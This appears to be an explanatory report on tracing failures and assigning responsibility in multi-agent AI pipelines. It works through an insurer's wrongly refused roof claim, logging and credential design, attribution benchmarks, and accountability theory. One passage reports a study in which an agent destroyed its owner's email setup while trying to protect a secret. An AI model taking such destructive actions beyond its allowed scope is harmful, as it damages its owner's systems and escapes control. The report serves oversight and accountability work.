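Suppose a storm lifts tiles from a customer's roof. The customer sends an $8,000 repair quote and a roofer's report, which reads, "Storm lifted the tiles. Some wear, normal for the roof's age." The policy covers storm damage and excludes damage caused by wear. The insurer refuses the claim, the customer complains, and a claims handler concludes that the insurer owes $7,500. The log contains five steps:

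| Step | Agent | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Cause: storm. Quote: $8,000. Roof worn. |
| 2 | Policy | Not covered, because the policy excludes wear |
| 3 | Assessor | Payment of $0 |
| 4 | Writer | Letter refusing the claim because of wear |
| 5 | Reviewer | Approved |

The reader agent left out that the wear was normal. The policy agent applied the exclusion even though the record gave the storm as the cause. The reviewer agent, which now has the customer's documents, missed both mistakes. The assessor and writer agents handled their inputs correctly.

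### What the log has to contain

The table above shows only outputs, and many real logs contain little more. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete logs. An agent searching for the step that caused each failure found it in 30% of cases with the complete log and 19% when the log omitted the inputs to the agents in the run. In the refused claim, someone who saw only the outputs would read "Roof worn" and could not know that the roofer had called the wear normal.

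The insurer should record at least the following:

| What to record | What it could settle in the refused claim |
|---|---|
| Each step's full input and output | Whether the policy agent saw the roofer's report or only "Roof worn" |
| Instructions | Whether someone told the reader agent to shorten its notes |
| Model version and settings | Whether the insurer can rerun the step as it was |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the policy agent looked up the right clause |
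| Sources and their versions | Which policy wording applied on the day of the storm |
| Checks, approvals and retries | Whether the reviewer agent had rejected an earlier draft |
| Delegations | Who put each agent to work, and with what authority |

A log can include every action and still leave out details an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of important actions that appear in the log separately from the share of necessary details kept for each one. A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if the log has no field for approvals, an investigator cannot use it to prove that the reviewer agent approved a letter before it went out.

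Nian and colleagues also measure how much of a delegation chain the log preserves. The chain runs from whoever carried out an action back to the person who started the work. For the insurer's water damage claims, it runs from the policy agent to the orchestrator to the head of claims. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions whose full chain can be recovered. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of chain members an investigator can recover, counting back from the action to the first gap. Suppose ten actions each have a chain of three members. If the log preserves the whole chain for six of them and only the acting agent for the other four, completeness is 60% and depth is 2.2.

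Good records need not slow the pipeline down. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks and logs each tool call before it runs, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It records the agent that acted, but only part of the chain behind it. The researchers relied on tools they had built themselves and have not yet fully audited a working system.

The log must also be hard to alter, especially if the vendor keeps it and might be at fault. An append-only log prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. A stronger kind stores in each entry a short code computed from the previous one, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the code in the next. Digital signatures also let an outsider verify the log. The insurer has to protect the log from the start, because a signature added after a complaint cannot show that the log was unchanged before then.

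If the logs are missing, it may still be possible to tell which agent wrote a piece of text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. In tests with four to six agents, the signal linked 82–87% of the text to the right agent. It cannot show what an agent had read or whether anyone approved the result. But complete logs hold a great deal of personal information, and *Auditable Agents* does not work out how to reconcile them with privacy law.

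### Credentials that tie an agent to its owner

A log entry that reads "policy agent" is of little use if nobody can tell which company's agent it was or which model it used. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a digital identity with four parts. The first is a code computed from the agent's model, which changes if someone alters the model. The second is a profile of the agent's usual behaviour, which could reveal that the agent has been secretly replaced. The third is a cryptographic key that lets the agent prove its identity. The fourth is a signed delegation that states who is responsible for the agent, what it may do and when its authority ends.

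The design is for open markets where anyone can register an agent and strangers have to trust one another. An insurer that knows its vendor could manage with a simpler signed credential. The insurer probably could not compute the model's code itself, because developers of commercial models rarely give customers access to the internal files. The vendor or the developer would have to supply the code and report any change.

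Credentials establish who allowed an agent to act, but not what the agent then did. A valid credential would show that the policy agent had authority to decide the roof claim that day, but the insurer would still need the log to see why the agent refused it. Nian and colleagues note that delegation tokens, a similar proposal, also cover only the moment of authorisation.

### What counts as the decisive error

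Most research on failure attribution looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines it using an imagined rerun in which one step is corrected, everything before it stays the same, and the later agents respond to the corrected work.

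The first visible mistake is not always the one that caused the failure, because a later agent may repair it or it may make no difference to the result. In the refused claim, correcting the policy agent's decision would almost certainly lead to payment. Whether the reader agent's omission also caused the refusal depends on what the policy agent would have done with the roofer's full sentence, which we can't determine from the log.

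### Methods for finding it

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask which step was decisive. The model's input then includes the outcome, but it may miss a detail in a long log. Alternatively, the model can read the log one step at a time and stop at the first step it labels as the error. In the refused claim, it would have to assess "Roof worn" before reading what the policy agent did with those words.

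Binary search locates an error by repeatedly splitting the log in half and keeping the half judged to contain the error. A log of 128 steps takes only seven judgments, but one wrong judgment early on discards the part that contains the error.

A dependency graph links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DeFA, that uses two such graphs. A model first maps how information moved through the whole run and flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements. It then traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated it, made it worse or corrected it. Finally, it compares the suspected errors and picks the decisive one. The graphs resemble REPA's calculation of how an error spreads, but DeFA works backwards from a failure that has already happened.

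In one of DeFA's examples, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, where the correct information was available but the agent misused it.

Links alone may not be enough to trace a failure. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) had a model examine selected hand-offs and judge whether the receiving agent had introduced, passed on or repaired an error. Adding the links to a whole-log reading gave mixed results, but adding these judgements as well raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of logs where they tested this. The method cost about $1.90 in total for the study's 1,228 logs.

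All of these methods rely on a model's interpretation of what happened. Replay tests that interpretation by changing one step and rerunning the steps after it. Liao and colleagues instead ask a model to predict what would happen after the change. This avoids the rerun, but the prediction could be wrong. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) compares repeated runs of the same task to find the actions most closely associated with failure. This suits tasks that sometimes succeed, but if the policy agent refuses the roof claim every time, there is no successful run to compare.

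### How accurate the methods are

The field's first benchmark, Who&When (2025), has 184 logs of failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the original tests, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step only 14.2%. People still quote these figures, but the models tested are now out of date.

Part of the difficulty came from the benchmark. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause because the logs contain only outputs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failure often has several plausible causes, while most benchmarks accept only one. It concludes that benchmark limitations largely explain the earlier poor results.

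On TraceElephant, published in April 2026, Chen and colleagues' agent identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%. Adding replay raised these figures to 66.7% and 33.3%, which means it found the decisive step in only six more of the 220 failures. The method used replay only to check steps that a model had already proposed, which may have limited the gain.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) is much larger, with 12,326 deliberately created failures. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then injects an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, it keeps only the cases where the error turned success into failure. This method identifies the cause more reliably than an expert's opinion of a log.

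In October 2026, Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods on both benchmarks. Its best results came with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Who&When: right agent | Who&When: right step | Who&When Pro: right agent | Who&When Pro: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
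| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The Pro results cover a sample of 300 text logs, 89 of which counted towards agent accuracy. DeFA's figures are about the best available for either benchmark, although Liao and colleagues also report gains over earlier methods on Who&When. The three simpler methods do not always rank in the same order. On TraceElephant, reading the whole log found the right step more often than going through it step by step or using binary search.

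The choice of model may matter as much as the method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models with a plain prompt on about half of the Who&When logs. Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in about 71% of these cases and the right step in about 46%, not far below DeFA.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were right in no more than 14.3%. The researchers conclude that such models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers. That may be true, but the classifiers were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so they could also have learned patterns such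 as where errors usually occur.

Failures are still hard to trace in long logs. On Who&When logs with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, its answer was within three steps of the marked step in 71.7% of cases, so a person can at least use it to decide where to start reading.

### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

Injected errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. Both benchmarks include logs from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. Guo and colleagues' method found the right step in 31.0% of Magentic-One's natural failures and 80.9% of its injected ones.

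Length explains some of this gap. The natural logs average about 29 steps, and accuracy on the injected logs fell to 56.1% when they had more than seven agent steps. Uncertain labels probably explain some of it too. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the TraceElephant failures separately, their agreement on which step caused each failure was 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

But injected errors also appear to stand out more. When Guo and colleagues' method flagged an agent as introducing an error at a hand-off, that agent's step was the decisive one in 59.5% of cases for injected Magentic-One failures and 11.9% for natural failures. An injected error interrupts a run that was going well, while a natural failure may involve several small mistakes and an unclear instruction, as in the refused claim. Real errors also tend to occur at the harder steps. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*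 (2026) tries to imitate this by creating sets of logs with errors concentrated near the beginning, middle or end.

The way researchers create test data can reveal which step is faulty. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 injected Magentic-One runs, one field still held the orchestrator's original instruction, so the injected step was the only one that did not match it. They removed the field before testing. A test that keeps the field partly measures whether a method can spot the mismatch.

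An insurer should therefore expect results closer to those on Who&When, where even the best methods miss the exact step about half the time. The insurer's five-step logs are much shorter than most in the benchmark, which should help.

### When three agents are wrong

Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic used a simple rule to assign blame. A wrong final answer is blamed on the stage that received a right answer and made it wrong. If all three stages gave wrong answers, the planner is blamed.

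This rule assumes, without testing it, that the executor and critic would have followed a correct plan. Correcting the critic would always have fixed the result, because the critic's answer was the final one. Correcting the executor would have worked if the critic had kept the right answer, and correcting the planner would have worked only if both later agents had kept it. The planner's error therefore meets the definition of the decisive error if the assumption holds. But an executor that cannot solve a hard logic question might have got it wrong whatever the planner wrote.

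The rule also doesn't account for which wrong answer each agent gave. Suppose the right answer is C, the planner chooses A, the executor changes it to B, and the critic keeps B. Barrak's rule attributes the failure to the planner, although the executor introduced the answer that reached the user. Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrepaired failures start with the planner, but part of that result is an artifact of the rule.

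Chen and colleagues would blame a different agent, because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent. When all three answers are wrong, this would usually be the critic. In the refused claim, it would be the reviewer agent, which could have compared the letter with the roofer's report. Accuracy scores on TraceElephant and Who&When therefore measure performance on somewhat different tasks.

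*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks every step that contributed to a failure rather than choosing one. This is more useful for repairs, since the insurer could improve the reader, policy and reviewer agents.

Barrak's rule also needs the correct answer. Chen and colleagues' agent can work without it, but its accuracy then fell from 65.9% to 59.1% in identifying the agent that caused the failure and from 30.3% to 26.1% in identifying the step. An insurer investigating a complaint can get the correct answer by having a claims handler work out the right decision first.

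### Replaying the refused claim

The claims handler can now test each suspect. The reruns must use the same models, instructions and policy wording as the original, and they must not send real letters or payments. Agents do not always give the same answer twice, so the handler repeats each test 20 times. The results here are invented:

| What the handler changes | Reruns that correctly pay $7,500 |
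|---|---|
| Nothing (policy agent onwards runs again) | 2 of 20 |
| Restores the roofer's full sentence to the reader agent's record | 15 of 20 |
| Corrects the policy agent's decision to "covered" | 20 of 20 |
| Makes the reviewer agent return the claim to the policy agent, quoting the report | 18 of 20 |

The row with no changes is essential because it shows how often the pipeline pays the claim without a correction. If it had paid in 12 of those 20 runs, the original refusal would have been mostly bad luck, and payment after a correction would be weak evidence that the corrected step had caused the refusal.

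Each correction should also be as small as possible. The handler restores only the words that the reader agent left out. If the handler instead wrote that wear had not caused the damage, the correction would give the policy agent the conclusion and make the reader agent's omission look more important than it was.

When agents' outputs vary between runs, a change counts as turning failure into success only if it does so often enough. If the handler requires success in more than half of the reruns, the changes at steps 1, 2 and 5 all qualify, and the reader agent's omission is the decisive error because it came first. If restoring the sentence had worked in only eight of the 20 reruns, the policy agent's error would have been the decisive one. The threshold can therefore change which agent the insurer names, so the handler should set it before seeing the results.

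Testing every suspect step is practical in a five-step pipeline. Each test requires someone to write a correct version of the step, so in a log of 130 steps it makes more sense to shortlist steps with a method such as DeFA and replay only those.

### Why the cause does not settle the blame

Replay shows that a fuller record would probably have led to payment, but it doesn't show that the reader agent's builder was at fault. The vendor may have told the agent to keep its notes short because the insurer wanted to reduce costs. The insurer may have approved that instruction after seeing tests only on roofs without wear. The agent would then have done what both companies asked.

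Which error counts as decisive also depends on a convention. Correcting any one of three errors would have saved the claim, and the decisive error is defined as the earliest. The earliest error is not necessarily the worst or the easiest to prevent. The policy agent arguably made the plainer error when it applied an exclusion for wear to damage that its own record attributed to a storm.

Finally, these methods can identify only steps in the log. If the head of claims had required a person to read every refusal, the handler might have spotted the mistake before the letter went out. The decision not to require this came months before the claim, so no search of the claim's log could identify it as the cause. To decide who was at fault, the insurer has to ask who knew that short notes could mislead the policy agent and who had the authority to change them.

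## Deciding who must answer for each stage

Suppose the insurer investigates the instruction to keep the reader agent's notes short, which led to the refusal of the roof claim. The vendor engineer who wrote the instruction had never read the policy's exclusion for wear. The insurer's policy specialist knew about the exclusion but had never seen the instruction. The head of claims could have rejected the instruction but approved it after seeing tests on roofs without wear. All three contributed to the refusal, but none had both the knowledge and the authority to prevent it.

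### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility, and preferred to judge each person on what they did.

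*Designing Responsibility* (2017), a later paper by Thompson, sets two conditions for holding a person responsible. The person's act or omission must have helped cause the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse for someone who should have known better. To be held responsible, an oil executive doesn't need to have foreseen which safety procedure a drilling team would skip, only that teams in a hurry tend to skip some. The head of claims therefore has a weak excuse, because anyone running a claims department should expect old roofs to have some wear. The engineer's excuse is better if nobody told her about the exclusion.

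Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it excused one person, it would excuse each of the others, and nobody would be responsible.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had email accounts and broad control of their own computers. One agent destroyed its owner's email setup after someone else asked it to protect a secret. The paper lists five candidates for blame without choosing among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access, and the company that trained the model. Thompson's conditions suggest that choosing one may be unnecessary, since several of these people could have acted differently and each could answer for their own part.

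*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes four ways to assign responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. People can hold the whole organisation to account, or its most senior person, or any member for everything the group did, or each member for their own contribution. An insurer can use more than one of these. A customer should be able to hold the company to account without finding out who wrote an instruction. The board can question the head of claims, who can then question each member of staff about their own part. Holding any member responsible for everything is rarely fair, except in small groups that decide together.

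### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four reasons why nobody might answer for harm done with computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, apply them to machine learning. All four could occur in the claims pipeline:

| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Many hands | The vendor wrote the instruction, the insurer approved it, and another company trained the model |
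| "Bugs" | The vendor calls a misread quote an unavoidable error |
| The computer as scapegoat | The insurer tells the customer that "the system" refused the claim |
| Ownership without liability | The vendor sells the pipeline under terms that disclaim responsibility for its output |

Calling an error a bug is more persuasive now than in 1996, because even a good model makes some mistakes. The vendor could point out that the reader agent misreads 3% of quotes, the rate it promised. But someone at the insurer accepted that rate, and someone decided what would happen to the affected customers. Those people can explain their decisions, even if nobody can explain why the agent misread a particular photograph.

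Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but had no intentions. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the word "autonomous" now encourages this mistake. Engineers use it to describe a system that runs without a prompt at every step, while many philosophers use it to describe the capacity to choose one's own moral principles. Saying that "the agent acted autonomously" suggests the second meaning and hides the people who set the agent's permissions and deployed it.

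### What it takes to be accountable

Bovens's test for accountability requires an *actor*, a *forum* (the person or body the actor answers to), a duty to explain, a judgement and possible consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can include rewards. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information.

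Several practices that look like accountability fail this test. A vendor that publishes accuracy figures every month is being open, but nobody is obliged to defend the figures. A handler's signature on a payment shows who acted, but not which forum the handler must answer to. The head of claims would pass the test if the board questioned her every quarter about the pipeline's errors and could take the pipeline away from her.

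Cooper and colleagues add that people who suffer harm, or their representatives, belong in the forum. The customer whose roof claim was refused should therefore be able to demand an explanation from someone who knows the answer.

### When nobody could have known

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a harder problem. In its example, an office lift learns from traffic in the building and adjusts its own settings. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and no operator gave a wrong command. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap* because he argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, and nobody had enough control here.

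The claims examples, by contrast, do not show a responsibility gap. Anyone who had tested the reader agent on blurry photographs would have expected it to misread some amounts, and several people could have added a second reading. The problem was the insurer's failure to assign that work to anyone, rather than something inherent to AI.

A real gap could still arise if, for example, a model update led the policy agent to treat some harmless phrase as evidence of a flood, even though it had passed every reasonable test. Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might still answer for selling it without a proper warning. Similarly, someone at the insurer would have to justify letting an unpredictable agent refuse claims. Matthias also notes that society often shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through insurance and taxes. The insurer could likewise pay the claim without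 blaming anyone, so the customer need not wait for a decision about who was responsible.

Matthias thinks that having an expert verify every decision would not close the gap, because people build such machines for situations where experts are scarce. The claims handler has much the same problem, with time to review only about a third of the claims carefully.

### Whether responsibility can vanish in a group

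Some philosophers argue that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees consider such conclusions "too quick" in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person could act intentionally, contributed to causing it, and had a reasonable way to avoid contributing.

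Even by this definition, sometimes no one is responsible for a failure. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they mean Grand Central Station or Café Central, and each guesses wrong about where the other will go. Neither had an option that made a meeting more likely, so neither is responsible for the failure. Braham and van Hees call this a *responsibility void*. One could reply that both are responsible for not settling the place beforehand. That reply matters for pipelines because someone usually had a chance to settle the rules before any agent had to guess.

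Braham and van Hees also prove a more general result about procedures in which no single person can force every outcome. Under fairly broad conditions, such a procedure can rule out voids only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the same outcome. The insurer should therefore expect responsibility for a claim to be divided. For example, one person might answer for the recorded facts and another for the reading of the policy. The proof assumes that everyone knows the relevant facts about the decision, but the engineer and the policy specialist did not, so a real pipeline also needs someone to answer for how the separate parts are combined.

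### Whether more checkpoints thin responsibility

People often complain that each new checkpoint leaves everyone a little less responsible. Whether that is true depends partly on how one measures responsibility.

Suppose the reader agent misreads an $18,000 quote as $1,800, the second reading returns the same wrong figure, and the end check approves the letter. A different team answers for each step. The customer loses $16,200, which would not have happened if any one of the three steps had worked.

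The *Shapley value*, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, divides a total among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the average amount they add across every possible order of joining. Here the loss occurs only when the third failure joins, so the last team in each order is assigned all of it. Each team comes last in a third of the orders and so gets a third of the responsibility, or $5,400. With three more missed checks, each team's share would fall to a sixth, or $2,700.

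The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action alone decided the outcome. Any of the three teams could have prevented the loss on its own, so k is 0 and each team has a responsibility of 1. Adding more checks of this kind would leave each team's responsibility at 1.

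The measure falls when checkers vote. Suppose three people review each claim and two approvals are enough. If all three approve a wrong claim, one reviewer's refusal alone would not have stopped it. One of the others would have to refuse as well, so k is 1 and each reviewer's responsibility is a half.

| Failure | Shapley: whoever made the error | Shapley: each checker | Chockler–Halpern: whoever made the error | Chockler–Halpern: each checker |
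|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed checks, each able to stop the claim | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Five missed checks, each able to stop the claim | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Three reviewers all approve, when two are enough | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 |

Shapley shares always add up to the whole, so they are suitable for dividing a bill among companies. Chockler and Halpern's measure is better for deciding who has to explain themselves, because nobody can use the number of other people who also failed as an excuse. Under this measure, the insurer also has a reason to let each human checker stop a claim alone rather than have them vote.

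Neither calculation measures fault. A team that ran its check carefully and was unlucky gets the same number as a team that skipped it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define *blame* separately, taking into account what a person had reason to believe beforehand.

The complaint about checkpoints is most convincing on financial grounds. Suppose a careful check costs a company $20 and prevents $70 of harm on average. If the company expects to pay a third of any loss, checking saves it about $23, so the check is just worthwhile. If another company joins the chain and the share falls to a quarter, checking saves only $17.50, so skipping it is cheaper. People may also relax when they know that others are checking, as bystanders do. The insurer can reduce both effects by judging each party on its own misses, measured with seeded errors, so that adding a checker doesn't reduce anyone's penalty.

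### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming this person protects the technology and the people who chose to use it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb liability.

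The claims handler who signs off the $180,000 quote recorded as $18,000 might look careless to someone reading the record, but the fault was in the screen, which didn't show the photograph.

Better records could make this worse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that ties every approval to the person who gave it. The paper acknowledges that the system cannot prevent someone from approving without evaluating, and compares this to how the law treats anyone who signs a document. The comparison is fair if the person had a real chance to read the document, but a handler without the photograph had no real chance to evaluate what they were approving.

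Blaming the handler and blaming "the system" are mistakes because both let the people who designed the review screen or set the $10,000 limit escape scrutiny.

### Liability firebreaks

Long chains make it harder to find someone who had control. Suppose the insurer's orchestrator for water damage asks another company's agent to price a repair, and that agent passes the photographs to an agent at a third company. The head of claims doesn't know the third company's agent exists, so she cannot be expected to audit it.

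Tomašev and colleagues first describe how responsibility would pass back along such a chain. The insurer would hold the pricing company liable under their contract, and the pricing company would seek compensation from the photograph company. Each company must verify the work it bought and cannot excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor.

The liability firebreaks they propose are points, fixed in advance by contract, where an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent that assumes liability in effect insures the user against the failures of other agents. At a firebreak before payment, either the pricing company would guarantee the price, including its subcontractor's work, or the claim would wait for the head of claims.

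A signed spending limit could support this by capping how much an agent can lose. For an insurer, though, a cap on payments limits only overpayments, so it would not have helped the customer whose $18,000 quote became $1,800.

If agents stop too often, human checkers will face the same excess of approval requests that makes them careless. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests that people approve rules instead of individual actions. An agent may act if the probability that its action satisfies all the rules is at least α(R), a threshold that rises with R, the severity of the action. The insurer might require 90% for a letter asking for a missing document and 99.5% for a refusal. If each action had a 97% chance of satisfying the rules, the agent could send the letter but would have to ask before refusing a claim. The insurer should base these probabilities on measured error rates, not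 on the agent's own confidence.

When the agent does stop for approval, the head of claims needs to see the quote, the policy clause and any fact that an agent inferred, as well as the amount. A message such as "Approve $17,500?" gives her no basis for a decision. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a record of delegation must show what someone authorised and under what conditions, in a form that a person can interpret.

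### If an agent cannot face consequences

One objection to firebreaks is that an agent has nothing to lose, so it fails the last part of Bovens's test, and it is hard to see how it could "assume liability" for anything.

One answer is that the agent's owner assumes the liability. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whoever builds a model into an agent is responsible for accepting and acting on the model's answers, and that the owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. On this view, an agent that accepts liability at a firebreak is communicating its owner's promise to accept it. Having agents accept liability then makes sense, as long as the insurer can identify the owner and the owner can pay.

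Other proposals would impose consequences on the agent more directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent post a bond before starting work and lose it if someone successfully challenges the work. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal from the company Evolutionairy AI, describes a system that would decide whether an agent had met its obligation, who was at fault and what loss resulted. The system could then release or withhold the agent's collateral and update its reliability record.

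A bond makes payment more certain, but the money comes from a person or company. A poor reliability record can stop others from trusting the agent with important work. This is useful, but Bovens would class it as control rather than accountability, since nobody has to explain anything. Both measures work best when whoever bears the loss can improve the agent.

The remaining question is which company should answer. *Delegation Rights* (2026) assigns responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk, which for a faulty instruction might be the vendor. Under the owner principle, the insurer should answer because it chose to act on the result. The two are compatible if the insurer answers to the customer for the whole decision and the vendor answers to the insurer for whatever the vendor controls, though a court might not agree.

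### Naming a person for each stage

The insurer can now name one person to answer for each stage and each hand-off. That person needs enough information to recognise a failure, the authority to stop the stage without asking permission, and working time set aside for the job. If any of these is missing, the insurer has to supply it or choose someone else. It shouldn't name two people for the same stage or hand-off, since each might leave it to the other, but one person can cover several stages.

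The person who answers for a stage should also answer for the hand-off into that stage, because they know what it needs. They must be able to open the customer's documents, or they would never notice what the previous agent left out.

Each agent's row in this table includes the hand-off to that agent. The hours are invented. The insurer's own copy would have names instead of job titles.

| Stage | Who answers | What they can see | What they can stop | Hours a week |
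|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader agent and second reading | Intake manager | Customers' documents beside the agent's records | All automatic reading of documents | 3 |
| Policy agent | Policy specialist | Documents, records and policy wording | All decisions on cover | 3 |
| Assessor agent | Claims cost manager | Quotes and calculations | All payments | 1 |
| Writer agent | Customer service manager | Letters, decisions and complaints | All letters | 1 |
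| Reviewer agent (end check) | Quality manager | Whole files and results from seeded errors | All payments and refusals | 2 |
| Claims sent to a person | Claims handler | Whole file, including photographs | The claim under review | 30 |
| Whole pipeline, including the $10,000 rule | Head of claims | Error rates, complaints, logs and the vendor's contract | The whole pipeline | 2 |

The people in the first five rows look at samples and error rates instead of approving individual claims, and they suspend the stage if something is wrong. Apart from the handler's reviews, the work takes 12 hours a week. At $60 an hour that is about $2,900 a month, so it pays for itself if it prevents two average-sized errors a month.

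Everyone in the table answers to the head of claims, who answers to the board. The vendor also names someone who answers to her for its models and instructions. The vendor may not change either until the people who answer for the affected stage and for the hand-off from it have approved. Under this rule, the instruction to write short notes would have gone for approval to the policy specialist, who knew about the exclusion for wear.

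The head of claims also has costs to keep down, so she shouldn't be the only judge of her own design. Thompson recommends appointing overseers who can answer for an organisation's structure and propose changes to it. They should be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because much of the best information comes from colleagues inside the organisation. The insurer could give this job to a risk manager who reports directly to the board and spends a few days each quarter with the claims team. Thompson admits the irony of adding people to solve the problem of many hands, but the overseers' duties are precisely defined.

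Naming people could also lead them to hide mistakes if they expect punishment for every error. But Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 for declining to judge the people who made the key decisions, because an investigation that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers. The insurer can hold people answerable without punishing every error if it usually responds to honest, promptly reported errors by changing the stage, and reserves discipline for people who conceal errors or ignore warnings.

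Finally, the insurer should test the table before a real fault occurs. It could plant a fault in the reader agent's test copy, report it to the intake manager and time how long she takes to suspend the stage. If she has to ask the vendor for permission, or is on holiday and nobody can act for her, the first row of the table is wrong.

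## Working out who is legally liable

Within the company, naming someone for each stage settles who must explain a failure. The customer whose roof claim the insurer wrongly refused just wants her $7,500. In principle she could pursue the insurer, the vendor of the pipeline, the developer of the model or even the claims handler. The table sets out the usual position, though details vary between countries and American states.

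| Legal route | Against whom | What the customer must prove | Would it recover the $7,500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Insurer | The policy was in force, a storm damaged the roof, and the repair costs $8,000 | Yes |
| Bad faith (many American states) | Insurer | The insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing and, in some states, knew this or recklessly ignored it | Yes, and perhaps more |
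| Negligent misrepresentation | Usually the insurer | The insurer owed her a duty of care and carelessly told her something misleading, and she lost money by reasonably relying on it | Probably not, since she disputed the refusal |
| Negligence | Vendor or model developer | The company owed her a duty of care, was careless, and so caused her loss | Probably not |
| Discrimination law | Insurer, perhaps the vendor | The pipeline treated people unlawfully because of race, age or another protected trait | Only if that explains the refusal |
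| EU data protection law | Insurer | The insurer refused her claim without real human involvement | Not directly, but she could demand a human review |
| EU product liability law | Vendor, model developer, sometimes the insurer | The software was defective and caused a kind of harm that the law covers | No |

### The customer's contract with the insurer

A contract claim is the customer's best option because what the insurer owes her doesn't depend on which agent went wrong or at which step, so she doesn't have to prove anything about AI. An insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to show that it applies, and the only evidence about wear is a roofer's report that calls it normal for the roof's age.

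The log might matter in a claim for bad faith. It would show that the reader agent had the roofer's full sentence, that the policy agent worked from only two words of it, and that no employee looked at either before the letter went out. An honest mistake is usually not enough for bad faith, but an insurer that had seen dozens of similar complaints and left the instruction in place would have a much weaker defense.

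The claims handler faces little legal risk from the customer. The handler is not a party to the policy, and in common-law countries an employer is generally liable for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work. If the handler had signed the $17,500 payment on the $180,000 quote, the customer would still claim the missing $162,000 from the insurer. The handler's risk would come from the employer, which might treat the signature as misconduct.

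### When a company blames its software

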